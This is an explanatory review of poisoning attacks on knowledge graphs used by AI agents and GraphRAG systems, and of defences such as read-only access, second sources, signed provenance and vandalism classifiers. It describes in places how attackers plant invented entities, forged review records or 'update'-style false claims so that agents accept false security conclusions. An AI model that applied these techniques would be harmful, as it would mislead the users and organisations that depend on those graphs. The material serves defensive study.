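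Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the nine-model test with a tool that queried a live, poisoned Neo4j database. The results were the same, including 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under strict scoring, so the fixed response probably didn't inflate acceptance once the models had the false data. But the paper doesn't specify whether the live tool ran the model's own query or one the team had prepared, so it is less clear how often an agent would find the poison unaided.

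The main acceptance rates, which measure how often models accept false data as true, come from the fixed tool, not the production graph. The production experiments show that someone can write a few false entities into a graph of 42 million and that an agent will find and use them. But the paper never measured a success rate for the whole attack on the production system.

The study did not compare agents with people. A security analyst who saw the same chain of functions, and had nothing else to consult, might also answer yes. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues acknowledge that the weakness would then be in the data rather than specific to AI. Even if agents are no easier to fool than analysts, one false fact could spread further through an agent because it may answer many more questions.

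The models have since been superseded, and the paper warns that susceptibility may change between versions. The team tried two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, in the text-only tests, but every trial returned an error. As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or a direct critique, or to have run the same attacks on newer models. The closest independent evidence comes from agents given other kinds of false data.

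### Agents that can check the data

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) asked agents questions about small tables and altered what the agents' tools returned. In one example, the tool reports the highest revenue correctly but attaches it to the wrong shop. The original table stays correct, so an agent that rereads it can find the error.

In 118 tasks with a GPT model, the alterations lowered the success rate by between 26 and 39 percentage points, depending on the software framework that ran the agent. Some of the remaining successes came from the 14% to 26% of runs that never received altered data. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had accepted every false claim in Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' main test, did much better here. In one framework, its success rate fell from 100% to 68% on numerical tasks and from 100% to 96% on tasks with altered labels or meanings.

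In a smaller experiment that helps explain the difference, Tao and Yin gave an agent false data and then let it try again. The agent answered correctly in all 48 trials when the second attempt returned correct data, but in none when it returned the same kind of false data. Oracle Poisoning resembles the second case, because the false fact is in the store and repeating the query returns it again. The agent needs another source, which the main test didn't provide.

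*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI agents that solve security challenges. The attacker planted a false write-up among the documents the agents consult. The agents consistently adopted some false claims and rejected others, and some results varied between model generations. Whether an attack worked depended partly on whether the agent had evidence that could disprove the claim.

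Neither study used a graph database, so neither replicates the 100% result. But they suggest that the result depends heavily on the single tool and the narrow question, and that a newer model with no means of checking might do just as badly.

### Deleting the facts behind a SPARQL answer

Researchers at Paderborn University had already attacked exact queries without using an AI agent. *LoSA* (Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) targeted MST5, a system that answers questions from DBpedia or Wikidata. MST5 uses a neural network to translate a question into SPARQL, which a query engine then runs on the graph. The network uses vectors to interpret the question, but the query engine matches the stored facts without them.

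The attacker finds the entity that correctly answers a question and collects the triples that contain it and use a relation from the query. They then delete up to a fixed number of these triples and add none, so a false answer must come from the facts that remain. For example, if someone asks for the longest river in a country, deleting that river's length makes the second-longest river the answer.

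Pokharel and colleagues tested 208 questions. They counted an attack as successful if the answer changed, and excluded cases in which the system returned nothing.

| Maximum deletions | DBpedia success rate | Wikidata success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.9% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 11.4% |
| 9 | 25.6% | 9.9% |
| 11 | 23.1% | 8.9% |

If empty answers also count as successes, the success rate rises to about 70% on DBpedia and 60% on Wikidata. In most cases, the attack removed the answer without producing a false one. More deletions didn't help because beyond seven, the system mostly returned nothing, which a user is more likely to notice than a wrong name.

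The formal definition of success requires only that the new answer differ from the old one, so it may also include fairly mild damage. One of the paper's example queries is for the daughter of the person who discovered radium. If the graph lists both of Marie Curie's daughters, deleting one would leave a shorter but still true answer, which would seem to count as a success.

The attack worked mostly on questions that compare several things, impose several conditions or follow several links. Pokharel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the system represents knowledge in isolated fragments. A simpler explanation is that an exact query needs every fact behind an answer, so deleting any one of them removes the answer.

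Other questions were largely unaffected, with an F1 score of about 0.98 after the attacks. This is expected when only a handful of triples are deleted from a graph of a billion or more, because queries that don't use those triples return the same results as before. In an embedding model, the same deletions could have changed unrelated predictions.

The researchers ran the attacks on copies of DBpedia from 2016 and Wikidata from 2020. The results measure the effect of a deletion while it lasts, but not how long it would last on the live Wikidata, where other editors could see it and restore the facts.

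### Changing the facts after retrieval

*SPARK*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), describes an attack on agents at a later stage. These agents retrieve a small part of a knowledge graph, called a subgraph, and a language model uses it to answer a question. The attacker changes the subgraph after the agent has retrieved it and needs no access to the rest of the graph.

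The attacker first computes a signature of the subgraph from a Laplacian, a matrix that encodes how the entities connect. The matrix's spectrum, which is its set of eigenvalues, summarises the subgraph's overall structure. The attacker then looks for small changes that disturb this structure and make the answers worse.

Across six question-answering datasets, the attack reduced accuracy by up to 26%, with the largest drop on a DeepSeek model. This result doesn't show whether an attacker could make the model give a particular false answer. The paper describes the attack as practical because it needs only read access to the subgraph. Read access is enough to plan the changes, but to carry them out the attacker must also be able to alter what reaches the model.

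Some agents in such systems use learned vectors to choose a subgraph, while others follow links or run exact queries. *SPARK* makes its changes after the subgraph is chosen, so the attack doesn't depend on vectors. If the changes affect only the retrieved copy, checking the stored graph for false facts won't reveal them.

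## Why defences for embeddings do not protect exact queries, and where they still help

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues argue that embedding defences are "inapplicable" to directly queried graphs because of how the two kinds of system work, but they did not test this claim. The defences they did test, none of which uses embeddings, were keeping a history of the graph, prompting the model to treat its data as possibly wrong, giving it stricter standing instructions, adding a second source of information and restricting agents to read-only access. As of October 2026, nobody else appears to have published a test of an embedding defence on a directly queried graph.

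No experiment is needed to show that many embedding defences do not protect exact queries. A training defence changes how a model learns or combines vectors but not the stored facts, so a query returns the same data as before.

A data check accepts, rejects or flags facts in the store itself, so it can change what a query returns, even if it uses an embedding model to decide which facts to reject. The argument therefore doesn't rule it out as a defence for exact queries. Only experiments could show how many false facts such a check would catch.

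Xi and colleagues tried two countermeasures against ROAR, a training defence and a data check. The first trains the system on queries that contain bait, which does not protect exact queries. The second deletes the stored facts that fit worst, and if it deletes a false fact, exact queries stop returning that fact too. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues describe ROAR's countermeasures as techniques for the embedding space and therefore useless for exact queries, but that description fits only the training defence.

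### One false fact, read in two ways

Return to drug D, whose vector is (1, 0), and suppose the graph now holds nine genuine facts about it, each of which fits best with D at (1, 0). An attacker adds the false fact that D treats disease Y. Since Y is at (3, 1) and "treats" is (0, 1), that fact fits best with D at (3, 0). If the other vectors stay fixed and training ignores corrupted triples, D settles at the average of the ten positions, and its first coordinate is

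(9 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 10 = 1.2

D + treats is then (1.2, 1), and Y's score rises from −4 to −(3 − 1.2)² = −3.24. X scores −0.04 and Z scores −0.64, so Y still ranks last of the three diseases. To lift Y above X, the attacker would have to push D past (2, 0), which would take more than nine false facts that pull as hard on D as this one. Even then, Z would rank first until the false facts outnumbered the genuine ones by more than three to one.

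The exact query "what treats Y?" returned nothing before the attack and now returns D. The nine genuine facts don't match the query's pattern, so they don't affect the answer, and adding more like them wouldn't change it.

Suppose a training defence removes all of the false fact's remaining pull. D goes back to (1, 0) and Y's score goes back to −4, but the exact query still returns D.

An embedding model doesn't always dilute a false fact this well, because real training also moves Y. If Y is a rare disease that appears in no other facts, training can leave D where it is and move Y to (1, 1), where the false fact gets the highest possible score.

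### Poison that an exact query never returns

An attack that changes an embedding's predictions can also leave exact queries unaffected. Suppose one of D's nine genuine facts links it to a protein, P, and the attacker adds false facts about P until P's vector has moved two units to the right, which could take many facts if P is well connected. The true fact about D and P now fits best with D at (3, 0), so D's horizontal coordinate settles at (8 × 1 + 3) / 9, or about 1.22. Y's score rises to −3.16, slightly higher than under the direct attack, although every stored fact about D is true. An exact query for what D treats still returns only X, because the false facts appear only if a query asks about P or passes through it.

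Federated poison never appears in exact answers from the victim's graph, because the attacker sends false vectors and writes nothing in that graph.

Despite these cases, the two kinds of attack usually differ more in how the victim's system reads the data than in what the attacker edits. When a single owner holds the graph, most embedding attacks write false triples to it, including the 2019 additions, RATA, *MaSS* and ROAR. The attacker in these studies edits facts, and the vectors move because a model trains on the edited facts. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' comparison of attack types instead describes embedding poisoning as perturbing the embedding space. An exact query that matches one of the false triples returns it in full, even though the attacker chose it for its effect on a model.

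Changes to properties are an exception, since they have no effect on a model that learns from triples alone.

### Training defences

#### Noise-aware training

Noise-aware training assumes that some of the stored facts are wrong and tries to limit their influence. It gives each fact a confidence weight c between 0 and 1 and multiplies the fact's part of the training loss by that weight. Applied to TransE's loss, this gives

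L = Σ c · max(0, γ + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r, t′))

A fact with a weight of 0 has no effect on the vectors. The owner can set the weights from outside information, such as the reliability of each source, or the training program can estimate them from how well each fact fits the other facts.

One simple rule sets a fact's weight to c = 1 / (1 + m), where m is the squared distance by which the fact misses. With D at (1.2, 0), the false fact has an m of 3.24 and a weight of 0.24, while each genuine fact has an m of 0.04 and a weight of 0.96. Retraining with these weights moves D back to about (1.05, 0) and lowers Y's score to about −3.8, which undoes most of the damage.

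This rule works only if genuine facts outnumber false ones. If D has one genuine fact and one false one, both miss by the same distance and get the same weight, so D stays halfway between them. If there are nine false facts, the rule gives the genuine one less weight. The rule also fails for the rare disease whose vector moved to fit the false claim, because the claim now fits perfectly and gets full weight.

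These weights don't affect an exact query unless the owner adds them to the store. The owner could use them as a data check by recording each weight as a property and having queries skip every fact with a weight below 0.5. In this example, that would hide the false claim about Y. But every query would have to include this condition, and AI agents, which write their own queries, could leave it out.

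#### Adversarial training

At each step of adversarial training, the training program looks for the small shift in a vector that would increase the loss most, applies it, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. Developers hope that the model's rankings will then stay accurate when an attacker causes similar shifts.

In the drug example, X outranks Z as long as D's first coordinate stays below 1.5. The false fact moves that coordinate to 1.2, so X remains first. If D had only three genuine facts, the same false fact would move it to 1.5, and X and Z would tie. Adversarial training might place X and Z further apart, so D could move more before their order changed.

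Exact matching has no such margin to widen, because a stored fact either matches the pattern or doesn't, and the query engine has no learned parameters. Developers could train the language model that reads the results to question them, but that would defend the agent without involving the graph's embeddings.

#### Robust averaging

Robust averaging limits how far one participant in a federation can move a shared vector. If the same owners answer exact queries instead, the program that combines their answers collects rows and has nothing to average. Suppose three hospitals each return the drugs that treat Y, and one falsely includes D. The combined list contains D, with nothing to distinguish it from the genuine treatments. Even an ordinary average would give one hospital's false vector only a third of the weight, whereas the false row appears in full however many hospitals take part.

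The nearest equivalent is a vote that keeps a row only if at least two graphs contain it. This would stop a single malicious owner from adding a false row, but it would also discard every true fact that only one owner has recorded. Owners often combine their graphs to obtain those facts. In FedE's experiments, where each relation belonged to a single participant, such a vote would have discarded every row.

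### Plausibility filters can protect both uses

A plausibility filter scores each incoming fact with an embedding model and rejects the fact if its score is too low. If the filter runs before storage, a rejected fact never reaches the training data or the query engine.

Suppose the filter in the drug example rejects anything that scores below −2. The model trained on the clean graph scores "D treats Y" at −4, so the filter blocks it. The table compares this result with the results of the training defences.

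| Situation | Position of D | Y's score | Answer to "what treats Y?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | (1, 0) | −4 | Nothing |
| False fact stored, no defence | (1.2, 0) | −3.24 | D |
| False fact stored, confidence weights | (1.05, 0) | −3.8 | D |
| False fact stored, training ignores it | (1, 0) | −4 | D |
| Filter rejects false fact before storage | (1, 0) | −4 | Nothing |

The filter has to score the fact before the model trains on it. If D had one genuine fact instead of nine, training on the false fact would move D to (2, 0) and raise Y's score to −1. A filter that ran after training would then accept it.

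#### Mistakes cost more with exact queries

A filter also rejects some true facts, and losing them harms exact queries more than embeddings. If a filter wrongly removes a random tenth of the true facts, an answer that depends on three stored facts remains available with a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%. An embedding model may infer some of the missing facts from those that remain, but a query engine cannot.

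False alarms could also overwhelm the people who review rejected facts. If 100,000 new facts arrived, three of them false, and the filter rejected all three along with 1% of the true ones, reviewers would have to clear about 1,000 true facts to find the three false ones.

An owner could avoid these losses by storing a suspicious fact with its low score as a warning, instead of rejecting it. The query engine would return both, so true but unusual facts would stay available. The warning helps only if the agent or person reading the answer takes it into account.

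#### New entities have no vectors

An embedding model learns vectors only for the entities in its training data. Five of the six attacks by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues created new entities, so an embedding-based filter would have had no vectors for scoring their links. Rejecting every fact about an unknown entity would be impractical for a code graph, because programmers keep writing new functions.

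Retraining the model to give the new entities vectors could make the filter's results worse. The false security claim rested on a chain of three invented functions, each calling the next. If these functions have no other links and training ignores corrupted triples, TransE can place the first function anywhere and add the "calls" vector once to position the second and again to position the third. Both false links then fit perfectly and score 0. Genuine functions usually have many links that can't all fit perfectly at once, so the filter could rate the invented chain above much of the real graph.

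Developers could instead use a model that computes an entity's vector from its name and description. New entities would then get vectors without retraining on the false links, but the attacker could still influence those vectors because the attacker writes the names and descriptions.

#### Many properties have no score

The attack that altered a real function's security details added no entities or links, so a filter that scores only triples would have had nothing to check. The owner could write such details as triples and train a model on them, but the model would learn which values are common among similar functions. If most functions of that kind have passed a security review, a false record of a review will score well.

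#### An attacker can choose facts that score well

RATA, MaSS and Scorpius all select poison for its plausibility, which usually reduces its effect on the model. An attacker who targets exact queries doesn't face that trade-off.

Suppose the attacker falsely claims that D treats Z rather than Y. The clean model gives this claim a score of −1, which passes the filter's threshold of −2. With nine genuine facts about D, training on the claim moves D to (1.1, 0) and raises the claim's score only to −0.81. But the exact query "what treats Z?" now returns D as an answer. The filter still limits the attacker, who may have wanted to promote D as a treatment for Y but had to settle for Z.

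Filters are most useful against crude or careless false claims about entities that the graph already describes well. Xi and colleagues' test of a filter against ROAR provides no evidence that filters work well beyond these cases.

### Graphs built from text and searched partly by vectors

Some systems are neither pure embedding models nor pure query engines. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for relevant text, and a language model answers from what it finds. GraphRAG, a design that Microsoft and others have implemented, first turns the documents into a knowledge graph:

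1. The program splits the documents into short passages.
2. A language model extracts entities and relations from each passage, and the program merges them into one graph.
3. The program groups closely linked entities into communities, and a language model summarises each community.
4. When a user asks a question, the program searches for relevant entities, relations, summaries and passages, partly by comparing vectors.
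5. A language model answers from the results.

Each vector in step 4 represents the meaning of a piece of text, such as an entity's description. The vectors come from a general-purpose model that isn't trained on the graph's triples, so the training defences described above don't apply here either. But the search ranks its results, so a false fact has to compete with true ones for a place in the answer, unlike in an exact query.

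*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a consensus that the graph in these systems gives attackers a second target rather than adding a layer of defence. It adds that the headline figures from studies of such attacks are hard to compare because each study uses its own test set-up and definition of success.

#### Ranking gives partial protection

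In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran PoisonedRAG, an older attack that plants passages containing a wrong answer, against ordinary RAG and GraphRAG. On cybersecurity questions, it succeeded 97.4% of the time against ordinary RAG and 68.4% against GraphRAG. They suggest the rate is lower for GraphRAG because the language model may leave out the false claim when it extracts facts from the text, and because the search favours entities with many links, while a newly planted entity has few.

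The same paper's attack, GragPoison, overcomes much of this resistance. It plants text that replaces a relation several questions depend on, and adds supporting facts to give the planted entity more links. Under this attack, GraphRAG answered 81.1% to 98.2% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the dataset. Any wrong answer counts as a success, so these figures may include mistakes GraphRAG would have made without the poison.

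Liang and colleagues then tried several defences. Rewording the user's question lowered the attack's success by at most 2.9 percentage points, because a reworded question still asks about the same entities. A filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, could hardly distinguish GPT-4o's poisoned passages from clean ones. Given one of each, it would identify the poisoned passage about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

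Labelling each passage with the trustworthiness of its source reduced the attack's success rate much more, from 89.2% to 45.7% on one dataset. But the researchers already knew which passages were poisoned and gave them the lower ratings. The test therefore shows that accurate labels help, but it doesn't show that an owner could assign them.

#### False claims written as updates

*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that presents a false claim as recent news. The attacker starts with a true fact, invents later events that supposedly changed it, and ends with the false claim as the current situation. Because the planted text also contains the true fact, the poison extracted from it connects to entities already in the graph, where a search is likely to find it.

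Chen and colleagues explain the advantage partly through perplexity, which they calculate per token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a false claim is ten tokens long and has a probability of 1 in 10,000 given the true fact. Its perplexity is 10,000^(1/10), or about 2.5. If ten tokens of invented history come before the claim, have a probability of 1 in 1,000, and make the claim almost certain, the perplexity of the whole text is 1,000^(1/20), or about 1.4. Some of that drop comes from averaging over twice as many tokens. A filter that scores whole passages may accept a false claim because the text around it is predictable.

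The attack's success also depended on how GraphRAG searched. On questions about stories, KEPo produced the attacker's chosen answer 70.3% of the time when GraphRAG searched for individual entities and relations, but only 41.6% when it searched community summaries. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the small effect a short planted text has on how closely a whole community's summary matches the question. This resembles the dilution in an embedding model, although no vectors change here.

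Three defences barely changed the 41.6% figure. It was 41.3% when the system reworded the question, 41.5% when the model was instructed to ignore commands in the retrieved text, and 41.0% when a scan removed suspicious wording. The instruction and the scan were designed mainly to catch hidden commands, but KEPo's text reads like an ordinary account of events. The agents in the Oracle Poisoning tests likewise mistook altered properties for normal updates.

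#### Damaging a graph without adding false facts

The extraction step is vulnerable even if the attacker adds no false statements. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) made small edits to pronouns, names and other expressions that show when two passages refer to the same thing. Each sentence kept its basic meaning, but the extraction software no longer merged all the mentions of an entity, so one entity became several and the chains of facts running through it broke.

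Changing 60 of 134,072 words cut GraphRAG's accuracy from 95% to 50%. Swapping words for synonyms without regard to these references left accuracy at 85%. The test used only 20 to 30 questions per document, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop to 50% is unlikely to be due to chance.

Wen and colleagues also report that only 28% of the links in the original graph survived the edits. This figure is harder to interpret because a language model may extract different links each time it reads the same text, and the paper doesn't report how many links would have survived a second extraction from the unedited document.

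Wen and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, a language model used to detect poisoned passages, and a check that compared the edited text with the original. All three performed very badly, with F1 scores between 0.04 and 0.13. A plausibility filter would probably miss much of the damage too, because it checks the facts that reach the store and cannot detect missing ones. Link prediction might help restore some of the missing links, since it was designed for that, but they did not try it.

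Xiao, Chen and colleagues, in *LogicPoison*, also attack the connections between facts without changing the surface meaning of the text. They argue that GraphRAG's security depends on keeping those connections intact. If so, a filter that checks one passage at a time can miss the attack, because each passage may seem fine on its own.

#### The step these defences leave open

The defences in these studies act at different points between the source text and the answer.

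| Where the defence acts | Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | Perplexity filter | GragPoison | Little better than guessing on GPT-4o's text |
| Source text | Language-model detector | Wen and colleagues' edits to references | F1 score of 0.11 |
| User's question | Rewording | GragPoison | Success fell by 0 to 2.9 points |
| Retrieved text | Scan for suspicious wording | KEPo | Success fell from 41.6% to 41.0% |
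| Final answer | Letting the model use its own knowledge | GragPoison | Success fell by 0.9 to 5.8 points |
| Final answer | Comparing three answers for consistency | GragPoison | Stopped about 10% of attacks on two datasets and had no useful effect on cybersecurity questions |

None of these defences checks the extracted facts before the program stores them. A plausibility filter at that point could keep some false relations out of the graph, which would help whether the system retrieves facts by vector search or by following links.

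However, it would be difficult to build one from a standard embedding model. GraphRAG describes relations in free text, so two passages may word the same relation differently, and a model such as TransE would treat the two wordings as different relations unless the program first matched them. The graphs can also be very small. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, the clean graph had 347 entities and 379 links, or about two facts per entity. That is half the average in WN18RR, where a single well-chosen change could already do a lot of damage. With so few facts to position each vector, the model's scores would be a poor guide to whether a new fact is true.

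## What protects a graph that is queried directly

The Oracle Poisoning attackers invented entities and altered properties, and a plausibility filter handles both badly. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tried several defences that don't score facts. Of these, they most strongly recommend taking away the agents' permission to change facts in the graph.

### Read-only access

Neo4j, the database behind the graph, lets an administrator give the agents' shared session a read-only role. According to Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, this usually takes one change to the connection settings. Any query that tries to create a function or alter a review status then fails, whichever language model sent it. They report no trials of this defence, but database permissions are designed to block such queries. Because the role restricts only writing, it does not flag true facts as suspect.

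Giving agents read-only access prevents attackers from using them to change the graph, but administrators and the software that loads new facts still need write access. An attacker who steals an administrator's password or compromises that software can still poison the graph. So can one who plants a false statement in a source that the software reads, as Scorpius did with medical abstracts. Organisations that want their agents to record things in the graph would have to redesign the process, for instance by having agents submit changes for a separate program to check.

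### A second source that contradicts the graph

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues next gave three models a tool for searching the source code as well as the poisoned graph. The search showed that the invented cleaning function didn't exist.

| Model | Valid trials | Accepted the claim | Pointed out the contradiction | Rejected the claim | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
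| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

With the second tool, acceptance fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%. The drop is large enough to be convincing, but there were too few trials to estimate the remaining risk precisely. No acceptances in ten trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%, and two in eight is compatible with a rate between 3% and 65%.

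The organisation's work records had failed but the code search worked, probably because a function that is missing from the code doesn't exist. Many graphs have no source that conclusive. A medical graph built from research papers can be checked against the papers, but the check won't catch a false fact that came from a false paper.

An attacker could try to poison both sources, but this is much harder for a code graph because changes to source code normally go through review and leave a record of who made them. However, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested only a clear "not found" result. A real search might miss a function because someone had renamed it, and they did not measure how often an agent would then reject a true fact.

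### Earlier versions of the graph

An owner can also keep old versions of the graph and show them to the agent. When agents were shown an earlier version without the cleaning function, they treated the function as a suspicious recent addition. The paper gives no success rate for this test. Old versions did not help against altered properties, which the models still accepted 96.6% to 100% of the time.

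The contrast is a little surprising, because new functions are as normal in software as updated properties. If the agents treat anything recent as suspect, that will include a lot of genuine code, and the paper reports no test on genuine additions.

A program could use the history better than a language model does. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest checking whether a change to a function's security details coincides with a change to its code, since a real repair would normally change both. They also recommend logging every write, so that staff can look for entities created in an interactive session instead of by the loading software. They tested neither idea. A log by itself doesn't prevent a malicious write, and agents may give many wrong answers before someone reads it.

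### Telling the agent to be sceptical

Stricter standing instructions to verify all tool responses independently, or to treat outside data as possibly compromised, had no measurable effect. The models acknowledged these instructions in their reasoning but still accepted the false data. An agent with only one tool has no obvious way to verify a response independently.

The results of Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that system architecture, not textual instructions, determines what models trust. Acceptance fell sharply when they asked for an analysis instead of a yes or no. In one plain-text condition of another experiment, replacing a generic standing instruction with one written for an agent cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's acceptance from 100% to 40%. These results show that wording can affect acceptance, although the warnings they tried made no difference.

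They also let a model answer and then asked it to reconsider. In the general version, they asked whether any of the evidence might be unreliable. In the specific version, they named the cleaning function and asked whether an attacker could have inserted it. The table shows how often each model then flagged the data. Each figure is based on about 30 trials.

| Request and data | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
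|---|---|---|---|
| General request, poisoned data | 100% | 96.7% | 73.3% |
| General request, clean data | 100% | 96.7% | 73.3% |
| Specific request, poisoned data given as text | 100% | 43.3% | 26.7% |
| Specific request, poisoned data from a tool | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |

The general request is useless for detecting poisoned data because flagged answers are no more likely to rest on it than answers overall. If one answer in a hundred rests on poisoned data, so does one flagged answer in a hundred.

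The specific request appears to work much better when the data comes from a tool, but a defender who can name the planted function has already done most of the work of finding the attack. The team also didn't test the request on clean data. A model that doubts genuine evidence after a vague hint might well doubt it after a specific accusation, so the figures of 96.7% to 100% don't show that the models can tell true facts from false ones. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also caution that their tool returned the same data whatever the query, which might have seemed odd to a model that had been asked to look again.

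### Signed provenance

Provenance is a record of where a fact came from and who last changed it. If the record sits in the graph as ordinary text, an attacker with write access can forge it, and the forgery makes the poison more convincing. In the most sophisticated version of the attack, the planted data cited a code review, a penetration test and a security audit, none of which had taken place. When this data arrived as plain text, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted it in all 20 trials, having rejected the version without these references every time. (A separate test of Gemini with similar references gave 80%.)

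A digital signature makes the record much harder to forge. For a function in a code graph, it could work like this:

1. The loading software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the function's stored details and the code change they came from.
2. It signs the hash with a private key that only it holds, and stores the signature with the function.
3. When an agent asks about the function, the query tool computes the hash again from what the graph now contains.
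4. The tool uses a public key to check that the signature matches the new hash.

If an attacker changes the function's status from "unreviewed" to "reviewed", the hash changes and the old signature no longer matches. The attacker can't make a new one without the private key, so an invented function would have no valid signature either. Signing would expose altered properties, which version history failed to do. This works only if the shared session has no access to the key and the tool withholds or clearly marks anything that fails the check.

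The signatures must also cover links, or an attacker could add a false link between two genuine functions. Deletion is harder to catch because if an attacker removes a fact and its signature together, as the attackers in *LoSA* could, the query tool has nothing left to check. To detect this, the owner would need a signed inventory of what the graph should contain. The inventory would also have to specify the current version of each record, or an attacker could restore an old record with its old, valid signature.

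A valid signature proves that an authorised source supplied a fact and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the fact is true. If a developer gives a function a name that suggests it cleans its input, but it doesn't, the loading software will record the function accurately and sign the record. It would do the same with a false claim extracted by software from a published paper.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose signed provenance for the connection between agents and graphs, but they have not built or tested it. They write that even an unsigned record of who created each entity, and through which system, would have flagged all five of their attacks that added entities. That is plausible if the database itself keeps the record and users cannot edit it.

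### Rules about the form of facts

A graph's owner can reject some false facts by writing rules that every fact must satisfy, even without knowing where the facts came from. W3C publishes the Shapes Constraint Language, or SHACL, for checking RDF graphs against such rules. A shape is a set of conditions, and a validator reports the parts of the graph that break them. Dublin Core's *Shapes Constraint Language*, a guide to the standard, lists conditions on how many values a property may have, what type they must be and what pattern text must follow. Owners can write more complicated rules in SPARQL.

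In the drug graph from earlier sections, a shape could require that whatever a drug treats is a disease. This would reject the claim that drug D treats a protein, but it would accept a false claim that D treats disease Y, because the rule checks only the type. Such rules would do little against ROAR, whose attacker already discards facts with mismatched types.

Rules can also catch some deletions. If an attacker removes a river's length to change the answer to "what is the longest river?", checking the graph against a shape that requires every river to have a length will reveal the gap. Stricter rules force an attacker to add more. If every reviewed function must link to a review record, an attacker who changes a function's status to reviewed must also invent a record, which is possible for anyone who can write freely to the graph.

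SHACL checks RDF, but the code graph in the Oracle Poisoning experiments was a property graph, so its owner would need similar rules in another form. The planted data followed the graph's conventions, so rules that describe only those conventions would not have blocked it.

### Answering around a conflict

Some rules concern several facts at once, and breaking one shows that something is wrong without showing which fact is false. Suppose a database allows each function a single review status but holds these two rows:

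| Function | Review status |
|---|---|
| F | unreviewed |
| F | reviewed |

*Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases* (Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki, 2002) calls a database inconsistent if its data violates its rules, and notes that most of the data is probably still sound. Consistent query answering lets people use such a database before anyone has cleaned it.

The method considers every repair, which is a version of the database that obeys the rules and differs as little as possible from the original. This example has two repairs, each of which keeps one row and drops the other. Bertossi's *Database Repairing and Consistent Query Answering* defines a consistent answer as one that every repair gives. "Which functions have a review status?" therefore returns F, because F has a status in both repairs. "Which functions has someone reviewed?" doesn't return F, because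 only one repair gives that answer. An ordinary exact query would have returned F for both questions.

Listing all the repairs quickly becomes impractical, since twenty functions with two conflicting rows each would produce over a million. Much of the theory concerns finding the consistent answers without checking each repair.

The method can work only when facts conflict. If the attacker overwrites "unreviewed" instead of adding a row, the database holds only one status, doesn't break any rule and returns the false answer. "D treats Y" doesn't conflict with "D treats X" either, since a drug may treat several diseases. The invented chain of functions also didn't contradict anything in the code graph.

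An attacker might even exploit the method. Before the false row appeared, a search for unreviewed functions would have found F. Once the two rows conflict, F is no longer a consistent answer to that search, so a security team using it would miss F. The database therefore needs to report the conflict as well as return the consistent answers.

### Wikidata: open editing at scale

Wikidata can't rely on read-only access because it lets anyone edit. In 2017 a vandal changed its entry for Bulgaria, and iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem were told it was "Despacito", a pop song. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate at about ten edits per second, far too many for volunteers to read them all.

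Wikidata therefore uses software to rank edits by how likely they are to be vandalism. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) describes an early classifier that caught 89% of vandalism while cutting volunteers' workload by 98%. The classifier relied much more on who made an edit than on the edit itself.

Graph2Text, a model by Trokhymovych and colleagues, makes more use of an edit's content. It turns each changed triple into text by replacing Wikidata's identifiers with their English labels, and adds any changes to names and descriptions. A language model trained on about 100 languages scores each change. A classifier then combines the average score with details such as the age of the editor's account and the time since the previous edit.

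The model gave a randomly chosen bad edit a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 92.4% of the time when tested on three months of edits it hadn't seen. Volunteers would have to read 9% of the edits to catch 90% of the vandalism, and 29% to catch 99%. With ORES, the older system, they would have to read 55% to catch 99%.

These results are weaker evidence about careful poisoning. The test counted an edit as vandalism if another user had reversed it, so a believable falsehood that nobody noticed counted as a good edit. Trokhymovych and colleagues also had an experienced editor judge 1,000 edits. Graph2Text did equally well on these after they left out the 245 that the editor wasn't sure about, where one would expect to find subtle false facts.

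The model still depends partly on who is editing. It flagged anonymous users' edits 4.4 times as often as registered users' edits, down from 5.7 times for ORES. This disadvantages honest newcomers, and an attacker could benefit from using an old account with a good record. Even so, unlike a database with one shared session, Wikidata records which account or address made each edit, and it can restore the previous version.

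Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, a page on Wikimedia's public task tracker, records that engineers have since installed the full Graph2Text model on Wikimedia's servers. They did so in November 2025, after a request from Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies data to large users. A public stream of the model's scores for new Wikidata edits went live in July 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*. Before the launch, half of the requests took under about 0.4 seconds. The extra load then slowed the service, and engineers added a third copy of the model in August. These records cover the supply of scores to other programs and don't show that volunteers' own review tools have switched from ORES.

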